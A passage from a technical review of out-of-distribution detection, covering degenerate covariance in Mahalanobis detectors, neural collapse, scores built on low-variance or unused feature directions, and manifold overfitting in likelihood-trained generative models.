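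Zisselman and Tamar note that the projection removes only linear dependencies, though they found this sufficient in all their experiments. For data on the unit circle, for example, it removes nothing, so the flow still has to fit a degenerate distribution.

*ReMaD* (2026) deliberately drops directions by building a reduced-rank inverse, because features that barely vary in the training data would otherwise magnify noise. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) instead treats any deviation in a zero-variance direction of a degenerate Gaussian as infinite distance. Which convention detects more depends on the directions in which OOD features deviate. This matters in practice for classifiers because of neural collapse, in which the features of each class contract towards their mean. Some detectors score only the residual component that a projection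 would discard.

Fitting a separate covariance for each class brings back a problem from the square and the segment. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that the detector must then compare full log-densities, which include log det Σ. With ε = 0.000001, each zero-variance direction raises a class's log-density by about 6.9 compared with a direction of variance 1, so inputs near the classes that vary in the fewest directions look the most normal.

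### When the data are merely scarce

A direction can have zero variance in the sample but not in the distribution. Once their mean is subtracted, n training points span at most n − 1 directions, so the covariance matrix is always singular when n ≤ D. Suppose a developer has only 100 of the 28 × 28 images with a black border. At least 685 of the 784 directions then have zero variance, but the border accounts for only 108 of them. The rest, at least 577, would vary in a large enough sample. The developer can't tell the two groups apart from the covariance matrix, because all of these variances are zero. A real constraint becomes visible only when the rank stops growing as the sample grows.

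When the training data never vary in some directions, the variance norm gives almost every new image an infinite distance, including normal ones. The pseudo-inverse avoids these false alarms by ignoring all 685 such directions, so it also misses anything unusual in them. Cochrane and colleagues warn that with too many features for the sample size, essentially every observation looks anomalous. To check for this, they split the training data into two equal groups and find the distance R such that 50% of the second group lies within R of the first. A large R means that there are too many features for the sample size.

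Lyons and McLeod apply their method to pen strokes, describing each stroke by its signature, a list of features that gets longer as a chosen order increases. They report that any stroke outside the training set gets an infinite distance once the order is high enough. The method works well at moderate orders. On handwritten digits, with about 750 training strokes per digit, the AUROC rose from 0.870 at order 1 (3 features) to 0.956 at order 5 (63 features).

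A Gaussian detector becomes unreliable well before its covariance matrix becomes singular. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew 5,000 training points and 5,000 test points from the same Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. The test points lay much further from the fitted model than the training points. Random-matrix theory explains the gap. The variances along the sample's eigenvectors range from about 0.14 to 2.7. In the direction where the fitted variance is 0.14, new points still have a variance of 1, so that direction contributes about seven times too much to their squared distance. The training points have an average squared distance of 2,000, while new points average about 3,300.

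A threshold set on the training points would therefore reject most normal inputs. Setting the threshold on held-out points avoids this but lets nearby OOD inputs through. In the simulations, OOD inputs were recognisable only beyond a distance of 62 with 5,000 training points, and beyond 50 with 20,000.

Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated two classes with 1,000 training points each, again in 2,000 dimensions. The pooled covariance has rank at most 1,998, and the Gaussian detector's AUROC fell to about 0.5. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, the two methods performed similarly.

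Their results on real features are less clear-cut. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, the Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.859 for the Mahalanobis distance with a covariance per class and 0.782 with a pooled covariance. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN, the Euclidean distance was the worst, at 0.752, while the per-class distance reached 0.813. Each per-class covariance was necessarily singular in that test, because there were only 500 images per class and 1,664 features. They conclude that no variant is best in general.

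### What shrinkage can repair

One remedy is to remove the redundant variables. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (Tonini, Vandin and colleagues, 2024) does this for 119 strongly correlated measurements from a paper machine. The procedure regresses each variable on all the others, drops the most predictable one, and repeats until the others explain less than 80% of the variance of each remaining variable. This makes the matrix invertible, but the detector can then miss errors in the dropped variables. In the table of invoices, the procedure could drop the total, and an invoice with a wrong total would then pass.

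Shrinkage keeps every direction and mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)·Σ + α·v·I

Here v is the average variance over all directions and α lies between 0 and 1. Large variances shrink, small ones grow, and zeros become α·v. This counteracts the distortion in Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation, where the small variances were too small and the large ones too large. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) explains that the Ledoit–Wolf estimator computes the α that minimises the expected squared error relative to the true covariance. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies such estimators to classes with only a few examples and warns that a pseudo-inverse may hurt detection in this setting.

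Shrinkage helps less if OOD inputs differ mainly in directions where the training data already vary a lot. The distance divides deviations in those directions by a large variance, and a better estimate of that variance is still large. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines this limitation.

Shrinkage also does not distinguish a real constraint from a shortage of data. For the data on the line x₂ = 0, the optimal α is about 4/n and v is ½, so the estimator assigns x₂ a variance of roughly 2/n. With 1,000 training points, a deviation of 0.1 off the line gets a score of 5. With a million points, the same deviation gets a score of 5,000.

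## Do the features of trained classifiers become degenerate, and does that harm detection?

Training pushes a classifier's features towards a degenerate distribution, in which they vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. This often helps detection, because unfamiliar kinds of image tend to deviate in directions where training images hardly vary. The harm comes mainly from a different process, in which the network discards the information that would distinguish an OOD input from a normal one.

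### Why detectors model features

A classifier already computes features to classify an image, and there are fewer features than pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, while the ResNet (a common type of image classifier) that Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) study in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* reduces it to 512 features before its last layer.

Fitting Gaussians to features also has a theoretical motivation. Suppose the features x of each class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ shared by all classes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given x is then proportional to exp(w_c·x + b_c), where w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c is a constant. A neural classifier's last layer has the same form. It computes a weighted sum for each class, called a logit, then exponentiates and normalises the logits to get probabilities. Lee and colleagues used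 this to justify their shared-covariance detector, but the last layer has this form whether or not the features are Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi examined a network with only two features, trained on MNIST, and found that the classes spread out from the centre like spokes, which a shared covariance describes badly.

Features can also leave out irrelevant detail. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate density model makes every dog look much more anomalous than any cat. That ranking is useless for detecting other animals. Features that record only "dog" or "cat" avoid the problem, but they may also leave out what distinguishes a dog from a wolf.

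### Neural collapse

Developers often continue training after a network classifies every training image correctly. The features then tend towards a regular pattern known as neural collapse. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, list four properties, two of which concern the features alone:

- The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them, as far apart as possible.

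With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. In general, the cosine of the angle between any two of the C class means is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The C means span C − 1 dimensions.

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, track how features contract within each class using Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks the pseudo-inverse, and C is the number of classes. This quantity falls to zero as the classes contract. At zero, all training features would lie on C points, a degenerate distribution of intrinsic dimension 0. Kim and Yoon note that networks rarely reach zero in practice, so the variances are small but positive and the Mahalanobis distance still exists.

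If every within-class variance falls by a factor of 100 and nothing else changes, every squared Mahalanobis distance rises by a factor of 100, so the ranking of the inputs stays the same. The ranking can change if some variances shrink more than others, because the directions that shrink most gain the most weight in the distance. It can also change if the variances fall below the constant ε that software adds to the diagonal of the covariance, because the score then approaches a scaled Euclidean distance.

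Neural collapse may even help detection, since it leaves more empty space between the classes. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues in which more collapsed networks detected OOD inputs better. But neural collapse describes the features of training images, and if new images of the same classes scatter more widely, a threshold set on training images will reject too many of them.

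### Information loss

A network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If W has more inputs than outputs, there are directions z for which Wz = 0, and these make up its null space. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that

W(x + λz) = Wx + λWz = Wx

for any λ, so an input can move arbitrarily far in such a direction without changing the output.

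For example, a layer that adds its two inputs gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (10, −6). All later features are then identical for the two points, so no score computed from those features can separate them. The features before the layer still differ. A detector that uses the inputs to the last layer can therefore pick up differences that the last layer discards, but not differences that earlier layers discarded.

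Under neural collapse, the features of OOD images may fall either in the empty space between the class means, where they are easy to detect, or among the features of a training class. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a plot of the two feature directions with the most variance, the dogs overlap almost entirely with the cats. The network only had to distinguish cats from vehicles, so it did not need features that distinguish cats from dogs.

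Despite this result, the features might still contain a trace of the difference that another score could find, but training did not encourage the network to keep it.

### What low-variance directions contain

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested directly which features are useful for classification and which for detection. They sorted the 512 principal components, which are directions in feature space, by the variance of the training features along them, from highest to lowest. A simple classifier using all 512 components labelled 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and one using only the first 9 did equally well. With components 10 to 512, accuracy was only 20.5%, about twice the rate of random guessing. This is roughly what neural collapse would predict, because the means of ten classes span nine dimensions.

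For detection, they computed partial Mahalanobis distances, which include only some of the components. They measured deviations from the nearest class mean, as Lee and colleagues did, and used SVHN house numbers as OOD data. The first 9 components, which have the highest variance, gave an AUROC of 0.881, while components 10 to 512 gave 0.941. The full distance gave 0.939 and the Euclidean distance 0.893. The low-variance components were therefore better for detecting house numbers, although they were nearly useless for classification.

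Class labels didn't matter either, since a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together also had an AUROC of 0.939. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the distance works mainly by using information the classifier doesn't need, and should therefore complement scores based on the classifier's confidence. They combined it with ODIN, one such score. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against small ImageNet images, with no tuning on those images, ODIN reached 0.682, the single Gaussian 0.741 and the combination 0.863.

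### Scores based on the unused directions

Several detectors split a feature vector h into a part that matters for classification and a remainder. They differ in how they choose the split and how they compute a score from the two parts.

Cook and colleagues' Null Space Analysis (NuSA) takes the split from the weights:

NuSA(h) = ‖P_W h‖ / ‖h‖, with P_W = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

The matrix P_W removes the part of h that lies in the null space of W. For the layer that adds its two inputs, the score is 0.89 for (3, 1) and 0.24 for (10, −6). The detector flags low scores, so it can separate these two points even though the layer maps them to the same output. Cook and colleagues also add the score to the training loss, so that the network learns to pass on only the information needed to classify the known classes.

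The NuSA experiments used small networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as outliers, in all 252 possible combinations. NuSA did better than several standard outlier detectors but worse than three others, including the nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor. The small networks received their inputs from a larger network that had trained on all ten classes, so it had already seen the outlier classes, which weakens the test.

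ViM (virtual-logit matching), published by Wang and colleagues in 2022, takes the split from the variance of the training features. If P projects onto the components with the most variance, the remainder has length ‖h − Ph‖. As Kim and Yoon describe it, ViM turns this length into the logit of an extra "OOD class". With a scaling constant a and class logits l_c, the probability of that class is

ViM(h) = exp(a‖h − Ph‖) / (exp(a‖h − Ph‖) + sum over c of exp(l_c))

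An input looks anomalous if its remainder is long or if none of its class logits is large.

NECO uses the same principal components but takes a ratio, as NuSA does:

NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

Ben Ammar and colleagues base the ratio on a pattern they observed during training, in which the mean of the OOD features becomes increasingly perpendicular to the class means. If individual OOD features behave the same way, their projections onto the span of the class means are short, so their ratios are low. For vision transformers, another type of image classifier, they multiply the ratio by the largest logit.

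Every OOD feature can look normal even when the OOD mean is perpendicular to all the class means. Suppose each OOD feature equals one of the ten class means plus the same tiny shift in a perpendicular direction, with equal numbers of features near each class mean. The class means cancel out in the average, leaving only the perpendicular shift. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives a ratio of zero for the OOD mean, not for each OOD input.

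*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation of why many OOD features stay away from the classes. Before training, a network maps all images close to one point. Each training step then moves an image's features by an amount that depends on how similar the image is to the training images, as measured by the gradients of their features. The features of unfamiliar images therefore move little and stay near the starting point. By the same reasoning, the features of an OOD image that resembles a training class move along with that class.

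Ben Ammar and colleagues compared these scores on a ResNet-18, and the table gives the AUROC for each. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs of different objects, while SVHN images look different from both. "Top probability" is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and "remainder length" is ‖h − Ph‖ alone.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN |
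|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.851 | 0.921 | 0.754 | 0.773 |
| Remainder length | 0.761 | 0.902 | 0.460 | 0.725 |
| ViM | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.676 | 0.861 |
| NuSA | 0.857 | 0.958 | 0.703 | 0.884 |
| NECO | 0.866 | 0.959 | 0.703 | 0.886 |

ViM, NuSA and NECO beat the top probability on SVHN. But for the network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, all three did worse than the top probability, and the remainder length alone was worse than chance. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, NECO averaged 0.941 and ViM 0.936 across five OOD sets.

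### Low variance and low relevance are different things

NuSA's remainder contains directions that the last layer ignores, while ViM's contains directions in which the training features vary little. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) shows that these can be very different. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 7 and 6. Moving the features along a particular direction has exactly this effect. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, that direction lines up most closely with the highest-variance component, so a detector that keeps only low-variance directions discards it.

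Their method splits the features using a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the entries of Σ measure how strongly a step in each direction changes the logits. The component of a feature vector along the first k directions is its "decisive" part, and the rest is its "insignificant" part, with k chosen so that the two parts have about the same average length on the training data.

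The insignificant part gets the score

S_ins = −log(1 − average cosine similarity to the most similar training features)

The score for the decisive part is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, computed after rescaling or removing some feature values. The final score is S_ins^λ multiplied by the decisive score, with λ tuned on validation data.

Zöngür and colleagues computed the cosine score on different parts of the same ResNet-50 features to see what each part contributes. They call OOD data "near" if the data come from new classes that resemble ImageNet's, and "far" if the classes differ more.

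| Part used for the cosine score | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Whole vector | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Insignificant | 0.675 | 0.927 |

The insignificant part is the best of the three for far-OOD data and the worst for near-OOD data. The choice of directions also matters. When Zöngür and colleagues used low-variance directions instead, the far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.716. It rose back to 0.906 when they moved the direction that leaves the probabilities unchanged into the remainder.

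The full method reached 0.842 on near and 0.970 on far OOD data, compared with 0.814 and 0.965 for SCALE, which only rescales feature values. The insignificant part is less reliable on other networks. Its average over four OOD sets was 0.899 for the ResNet-50 but 0.762 for the smaller MobileNetV2.

### Using the distances to all classes

Lee and colleagues' detector uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon's MahaVar also uses the distances to the others:

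S(x) = −min over c of d_c(x) + α · (variance of d_c(x) over the classes)

where d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, after scaling each feature vector to length 1. A normal image should be close to one class and far from the rest, which gives a high variance. An image that is about equally far from all classes has a low one.

Under complete neural collapse, all class means are the same distance K apart and a normal image lies exactly on one of them. Its squared Euclidean distance is then 0 to that mean and K² to each of the other C − 1. The variance of these C squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C², or 0.09 for ten classes with K = 1. Kim and Yoon prove that the variance for normal images approaches this value as the classes contract.

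In this idealised setting, the variance term is closely related to NECO. Suppose the class means lie at distance R from the origin and average to zero. For a feature vector h of length 1, the squared distance to class c is 1 + R² − 2h·μ_c. Only the last term differs between classes, and its variance is 4R²/(C − 1) times the square of the share of h's length within the span of the class means. If NECO's components span the same directions, this share is the NECO ratio. MahaVar uses Mahalanobis distances and doesn't centre the features, so the relation is only approximate in practice. Kim and Yoon still found that normal features had a larger average share of their squared length in this span than OOD features in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

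Averaged over three ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, MahaVar had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.878 for the same distance without the variance term and 0.599 for the variance alone. Adding the variance term raised AUROC by about 1.2 percentage points for the two networks with more features than classes, but by 0.3 for a vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes, where the regular arrangement can't form completely. Kim and Yoon chose α on validation images that included OOD data.

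### Weighting the remainder

The length of a remainder treats all its directions equally, even if training images vary much more in some of them than in others. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, replace the length with a Mahalanobis distance. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it, on the features of normal medical images. If z is a feature vector and ẑ its restored copy, the score is

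S(x) = rᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ r, with r = z − ẑ

where Σ_r is the covariance of the remainders r on normal images. The method needs no class labels.

If MaRS used a linear autoencoder that kept the top k principal components, the remainder would consist of the other components. The remainder's covariance would be singular, but with a pseudo-inverse the score would equal Kamoi and Kobayashi's partial distance over components k + 1 onwards. MaRS can therefore be seen as a non-linear version of that distance.

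Di Salvo and colleagues tested MaRS on microscope images of tumour tissue, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Its average AUROC was 0.860, compared with 0.816 for the plain length of the same remainders and 0.853 for Mahalanobis++, the distance on normalised features. The weighting therefore helped considerably, but the gain over Mahalanobis++ was much smaller. On tissue images from other tumour types, species and laboratories, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better (0.838 compared with 0.834). On the skin images, where OOD means a different category of lesion, MaRS was the best of the nine methods but reached only 0.592.

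In one of the tissue tests, Di Salvo and colleagues also compared the average squared deviation of OOD images with that of normal images in each direction of the remainder. The ratio of OOD to normal was 1.64 times as large in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. This agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, but the OOD images, which were breast cell samples prepared by another technique, came from the study's easiest group. All six methods based on distances or remainders had an AUROC above 0.99 on that group.

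### The right directions depend on the OOD data

Li and colleagues tested how well any choice of directions could separate normal from OOD images. They trained a linear classifier on labeled features of both kinds of image, taken from four networks trained on ImageNet. Although no real detector has such labels, the classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images whose classes are absent from the training set. With features from a much larger model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the error (1 minus the AUROC) was still over 5 points.

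They call this error irreducible for every feature-based method, which is too strong. If OOD features surrounded a normal class evenly on all sides, a linear classifier could not separate them because it can only divide the space with a plane, but distance from the class mean could. In their experiments, however, the best of six practical detectors always did worse than the labelled classifier on ImageNet-OOD, so the classifier is a useful benchmark, though not a strict limit.

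Li and colleagues then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most helpful directions. They computed principal components from the normal and OOD features together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose the number with the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it achieved nearly all of the improvement possible from better use of the features. The top components are the directions in which the combined data vary most, whereas ViM measures the length of a feature vector's projection onto the directions in which normal data vary least.

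The same choice of components did not work for other OOD data. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection considerably worse on Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). A developer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect therefore can't choose the best components in advance.

Another of their experiments shows that emphasising low-variance directions can harm detection. They started with the usual covariance of ResNet-50 features and moved it gradually towards the identity matrix, which reduces the weight of low-variance directions until all directions count equally. The AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily as they did this, even though the fit to normal data got steadily worse. But in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test against SVHN, equal weighting did worse than the Mahalanobis distance. One difference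 between the tests is that SVHN's house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, while ImageNet-OOD contains ordinary photographs of new objects.

Low-variance and unused directions are therefore most useful for detecting a change in the kind of image, such as photographs replaced by digits or surface patterns. They are much less reliable for detecting new classes within the same kind of image. MahaVar, which uses the distances to all classes, shows a similar gap, with an average AUROC of 0.968 on iNaturalist but 0.730 on SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen to resemble ImageNet's. Combining such scores with the classifier's confidence helped in Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests, but Li and colleagues found that the benefit of similar combinations varied with the network and the OOD data. Combining scores also cannot recover a difference that the features no longer contain.

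### Features of language models

Detectors for language models can also lose information by averaging features. A language model computes a feature vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and a common detector averages these vectors over the text before computing the Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the averages can separate them.

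AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned vector w and a text with token features z₁, …, z_n, it computes

a_w(text) = weighted average of w·z_s over the tokens, with weights proportional to exp(β w·z_s)

A larger β gives more weight to tokens with a high w·z_s. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the value is about 1.93 for the normal texts in the example and 0 for the OOD texts. The detector uses M such vectors and sums the squared differences between the text and the pooled training tokens:

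d² = sum over j of (a_{w_j}(text) − a_{w_j}(training tokens))²

With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and a suitable set of vectors w_j gives the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance.

Training minimizes the average d² on normal texts minus the sum of log ‖w_j‖². Without the logarithm, the vectors would shrink to zero. When β = 0, this objective also leads to low-variance directions. Along a direction with variance λ, a vector contributes λ‖w‖² − log ‖w‖² to the loss. This is smallest at ‖w‖² = 1/λ, where it equals 1 + log λ, so directions with less variance give a lower loss. In a zero-variance direction, the loss has no minimum and w would grow without limit.

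Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a summarisation model, with BBC news articles as normal texts. The OOD texts were other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal texts, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of OOD texts on average, while the best of the other methods missed 27.8% and the Mahalanobis distance on averaged features missed 39.7%. The difference was largest for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the AUROC was 0.975 for AP-OOD and 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance.

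The results for an English–French translation model were much weaker. Using the features of the translated text, AP-OOD missed 70.4% of OOD texts, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is under the model. On legal texts, AP-OOD's AUROC was only 0.574. Hofmann and colleagues also ran AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model. They regard larger models as an open problem, because developers often keep the training data secret and the data are so broad that it is hard to define which texts are out-of-distribution.

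## What does maximum-likelihood training learn from degenerate data?

Normalizing flows, variational autoencoders and energy-based models learn by maximum likelihood, exactly or approximately, which means adjusting the model to raise its average log-density on the training data. If the data have a density p, the expected log-density of a model q equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the likelihood is highest at the true density.

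This argument fails if the data are degenerate. The data then lie on a set to which every model with a density assigns zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite for all such models. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) prove in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* that training can then learn this set without learning how the data are distributed on it. They call this manifold overfitting.

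### Why the likelihood has no maximum

A density must integrate to one, which limits how high it can be over a region with positive volume. If the data are uniformly distributed over a region of volume V, no model can have an average log-density above −log V.

When data lie on a line segment in a plane, the average log-likelihood has no upper limit. A model can put its probability in a strip of width w around a segment of length 1, which gives a density of about 1/w. Each halving of w doubles the density at every data point and adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the average log-likelihood. The model can keep narrowing the strip because the segment has no area. If the data lie on a d-dimensional set in D dimensions, halving the width adds 0.69 for each of the D − d directions in which the data do not vary. With Pope and colleagues' estimate of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10, each halving would add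 about 2,100.

An unlimited likelihood would do no harm if only the right distribution could reach it. The simplest example in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting* shows that others can too. The data take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two Gaussian spikes of equal width σ, and training can change their positions, their weights and σ. Once the spikes sit on the two points and are narrow, the average log-likelihood is

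0.3 · log(weight on −1) + 0.7 · log(weight on 1) − log σ − 0.92

| Weights on −1 and 1 | Spike width σ | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 (correct) | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.001 | 4.80 |

At equal widths, the correct weights always give a log-likelihood 0.58 higher, so the likelihood still carries information about them. But narrowing the spikes of a model with the wrong weights by a factor of 1.8 makes up the difference, and the spikes can be narrowed without limit. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are arbitrary, and any other positive weights would do.

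Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also trained a small variational autoencoder on 1,000 samples from this distribution, of which 693 were equal to 1. When they rounded its outputs to the nearer of the two points, it gave 1 a probability of only 0.53. It also put some probability well away from both points, which they attribute to its limited capacity. This experiment with one small network therefore illustrates the problem but does not isolate its cause.

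### The manifold overfitting theorem

The theorem extends the example to any smooth d-dimensional set M in D-dimensional space, with d < D. Choose any distribution on M that has a continuous, positive density r within M. It need not resemble the distribution of the data. Then there is a sequence of models, each with an ordinary density in the full space, such that

- the models converge to the chosen distribution,
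- their densities grow without limit at every point of M, and
- their densities go to zero at every point outside M and its boundary.

The proof blurs the chosen distribution with Gaussian noise of width σ and lets σ shrink to zero, so the resulting models converge to the chosen distribution. Their densities follow the scaling rule for blurred distributions. On M they grow in proportion to σ^(d−D). At a distance v > 0 from M they fall to zero, because the factor exp(−v²/2σ²) shrinks faster than any power of 1/σ grows.

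Dai and Wipf proved a similar result for variational autoencoders in 2019, according to the 2024 survey by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues. The lower bound that these models maximise has the same defect as the likelihood. For any fixed variance of the decoder's noise, some smaller variance gives a higher bound, so training that can adjust the variance pushes it towards zero. Their proof requires that M can be smoothly deformed into a flat space, which rules out a circle or a set with ten separate pieces for the ten digits. The 2022 theorem does not require this and applies to all models trained by likelihood.

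The theorem shows only that bad sequences exist, so training might still avoid them. The survey casts doubt on this, citing a 2022 study in which Koehler and colleagues report that gradient descent does not reliably lead to the right distribution. Training may also fail to converge, because the likelihood keeps growing along a sequence that alternates between two different distributions on M.

Under manifold overfitting, held-out points get the same very high likelihoods as training points because they also lie on M. Comparing the two therefore doesn't reveal the problem, which can persist even with unlimited data. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, the model memorises its training points and gives held-out data a low likelihood, and more training data reduce this memorisation.

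### An energy-based model on a circle

In another experiment, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a distribution on the unit circle whose density peaks on the right, at about seven times its value on the left. They trained an energy-based model with two hidden layers on these points. The model concentrated its density around the circle but put the highest density at the top. A second model compressed each point to a single number, then learned the density of those numbers. It followed the circle more closely and correctly put the highest density on the right.

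Results for both models varied with the random seed, and the published plots show the best run of each. Energy-based models also rely on approximate sampling during training, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The plots show behavior that the theorem allows, but not how often it occurs.

### What this means for detection

Along M, a model in the theorem's sequence ranks points by the chosen density r, which may be unrelated to the data. In the two-point example, the model with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives the rarer value, −1, four times the density of the more common one. A detector based on such a model may accept the rarest training inputs and flag the most common. Setting the threshold on held-out data controls the number of false alarms, but they can occur anywhere on the support.

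The effect of wrong weights on OOD detection depends on where the OOD inputs lie. They may lie on the support of the data but follow a different distribution. In the two-point example, if they always equal −1, the AUROC is 0.85 with the correct weights and 0.15 with weights of 0.8 on −1 and 0.2 on 1. If they instead always equal 0, halfway between the two points, and the spikes are narrow, both models assign practically no density to them, and the AUROC is 1 with either set of weights.

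Likelihoods from the sequence in the theorem would detect OOD inputs off the support almost perfectly, because the densities go to infinity on the support and to zero elsewhere. The theorem therefore does not show that likelihoods are useless for detection. Manifold overfitting alone also does not explain why Glow gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, since house numbers are presumably off the support of CIFAR-10.

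A model trained by maximum likelihood never reaches the limit, and its density off the data's support may still be far from zero.

Second, as the 2024 survey notes, the density can grow without limit on a set larger than the data's support. If the data lie on a line in three-dimensional space, a model can concentrate its density on a plane containing the line. Its likelihood is still unbounded, but OOD inputs in the plane may score as high as normal ones.

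Third, not every sequence of models that learns the right distribution behaves as well off the support as the one in the proof. The general guarantee of near-zero density off the support allows exceptions on a set of zero volume, and OOD images may lie on such a set. None of this explains why a network would put high density on images it was not trained on.

### Adding noise to the data

Dequantization, the standard practice of adding uniform noise to integer pixel values, puts an upper bound on the likelihood. If pixel values are measured in grey levels, the noise spreads each possible image over a cube of volume 1. A model's average log-density over a cube is at most the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the cube, which is at most zero. If pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound becomes log 256, or about 5.5, per coordinate, which is about 17,000 for a CIFAR-10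 image. With dequantization, the likelihood is highest when the model matches the density of the noisy data.

The ceiling is so high that much of the practical problem remains. In the earlier example of digit images with a black border, a model that learns that the 108 border pixels are always black has a log-likelihood about 600 higher than one that treats all their values as equally likely. Replacing the correct weights with 0.8 and 0.2 in the two-point example lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.58.

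Models that assign a probability to each of the 256 pixel values avoid the problem altogether, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The survey suggests this helps explain why the best variational autoencoders for images treat pixels as discrete.

Gaussian noise is another common choice. To test whether it helps, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues scored images generated by different models with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. Their two-step model compresses each image to 20 numbers with a variational autoencoder, then fits a flow to those numbers. The table also includes a version with the same two networks trained together by maximum likelihood.

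| FID (lower is better) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, no noise | 184.0 | 179.1 | 300.1 | 257.8 |
| Autoencoder, Gaussian noise | 185.9 | 183.4 | 302.2 | 257.8 |
| Autoencoder and flow, trained together | 163.2 | 158.5 | 252.6 | 261.8 |
| Autoencoder and flow, in two steps | 70.3 | 73.0 | 52.9 | 175.1 |

Noise made no useful difference, even at the best of the five levels tried. The third row shows that the flow alone doesn't explain the improvement either, since that row uses the same networks as the fourth. Network size doesn't explain it, because the first two rows used the larger autoencoder.

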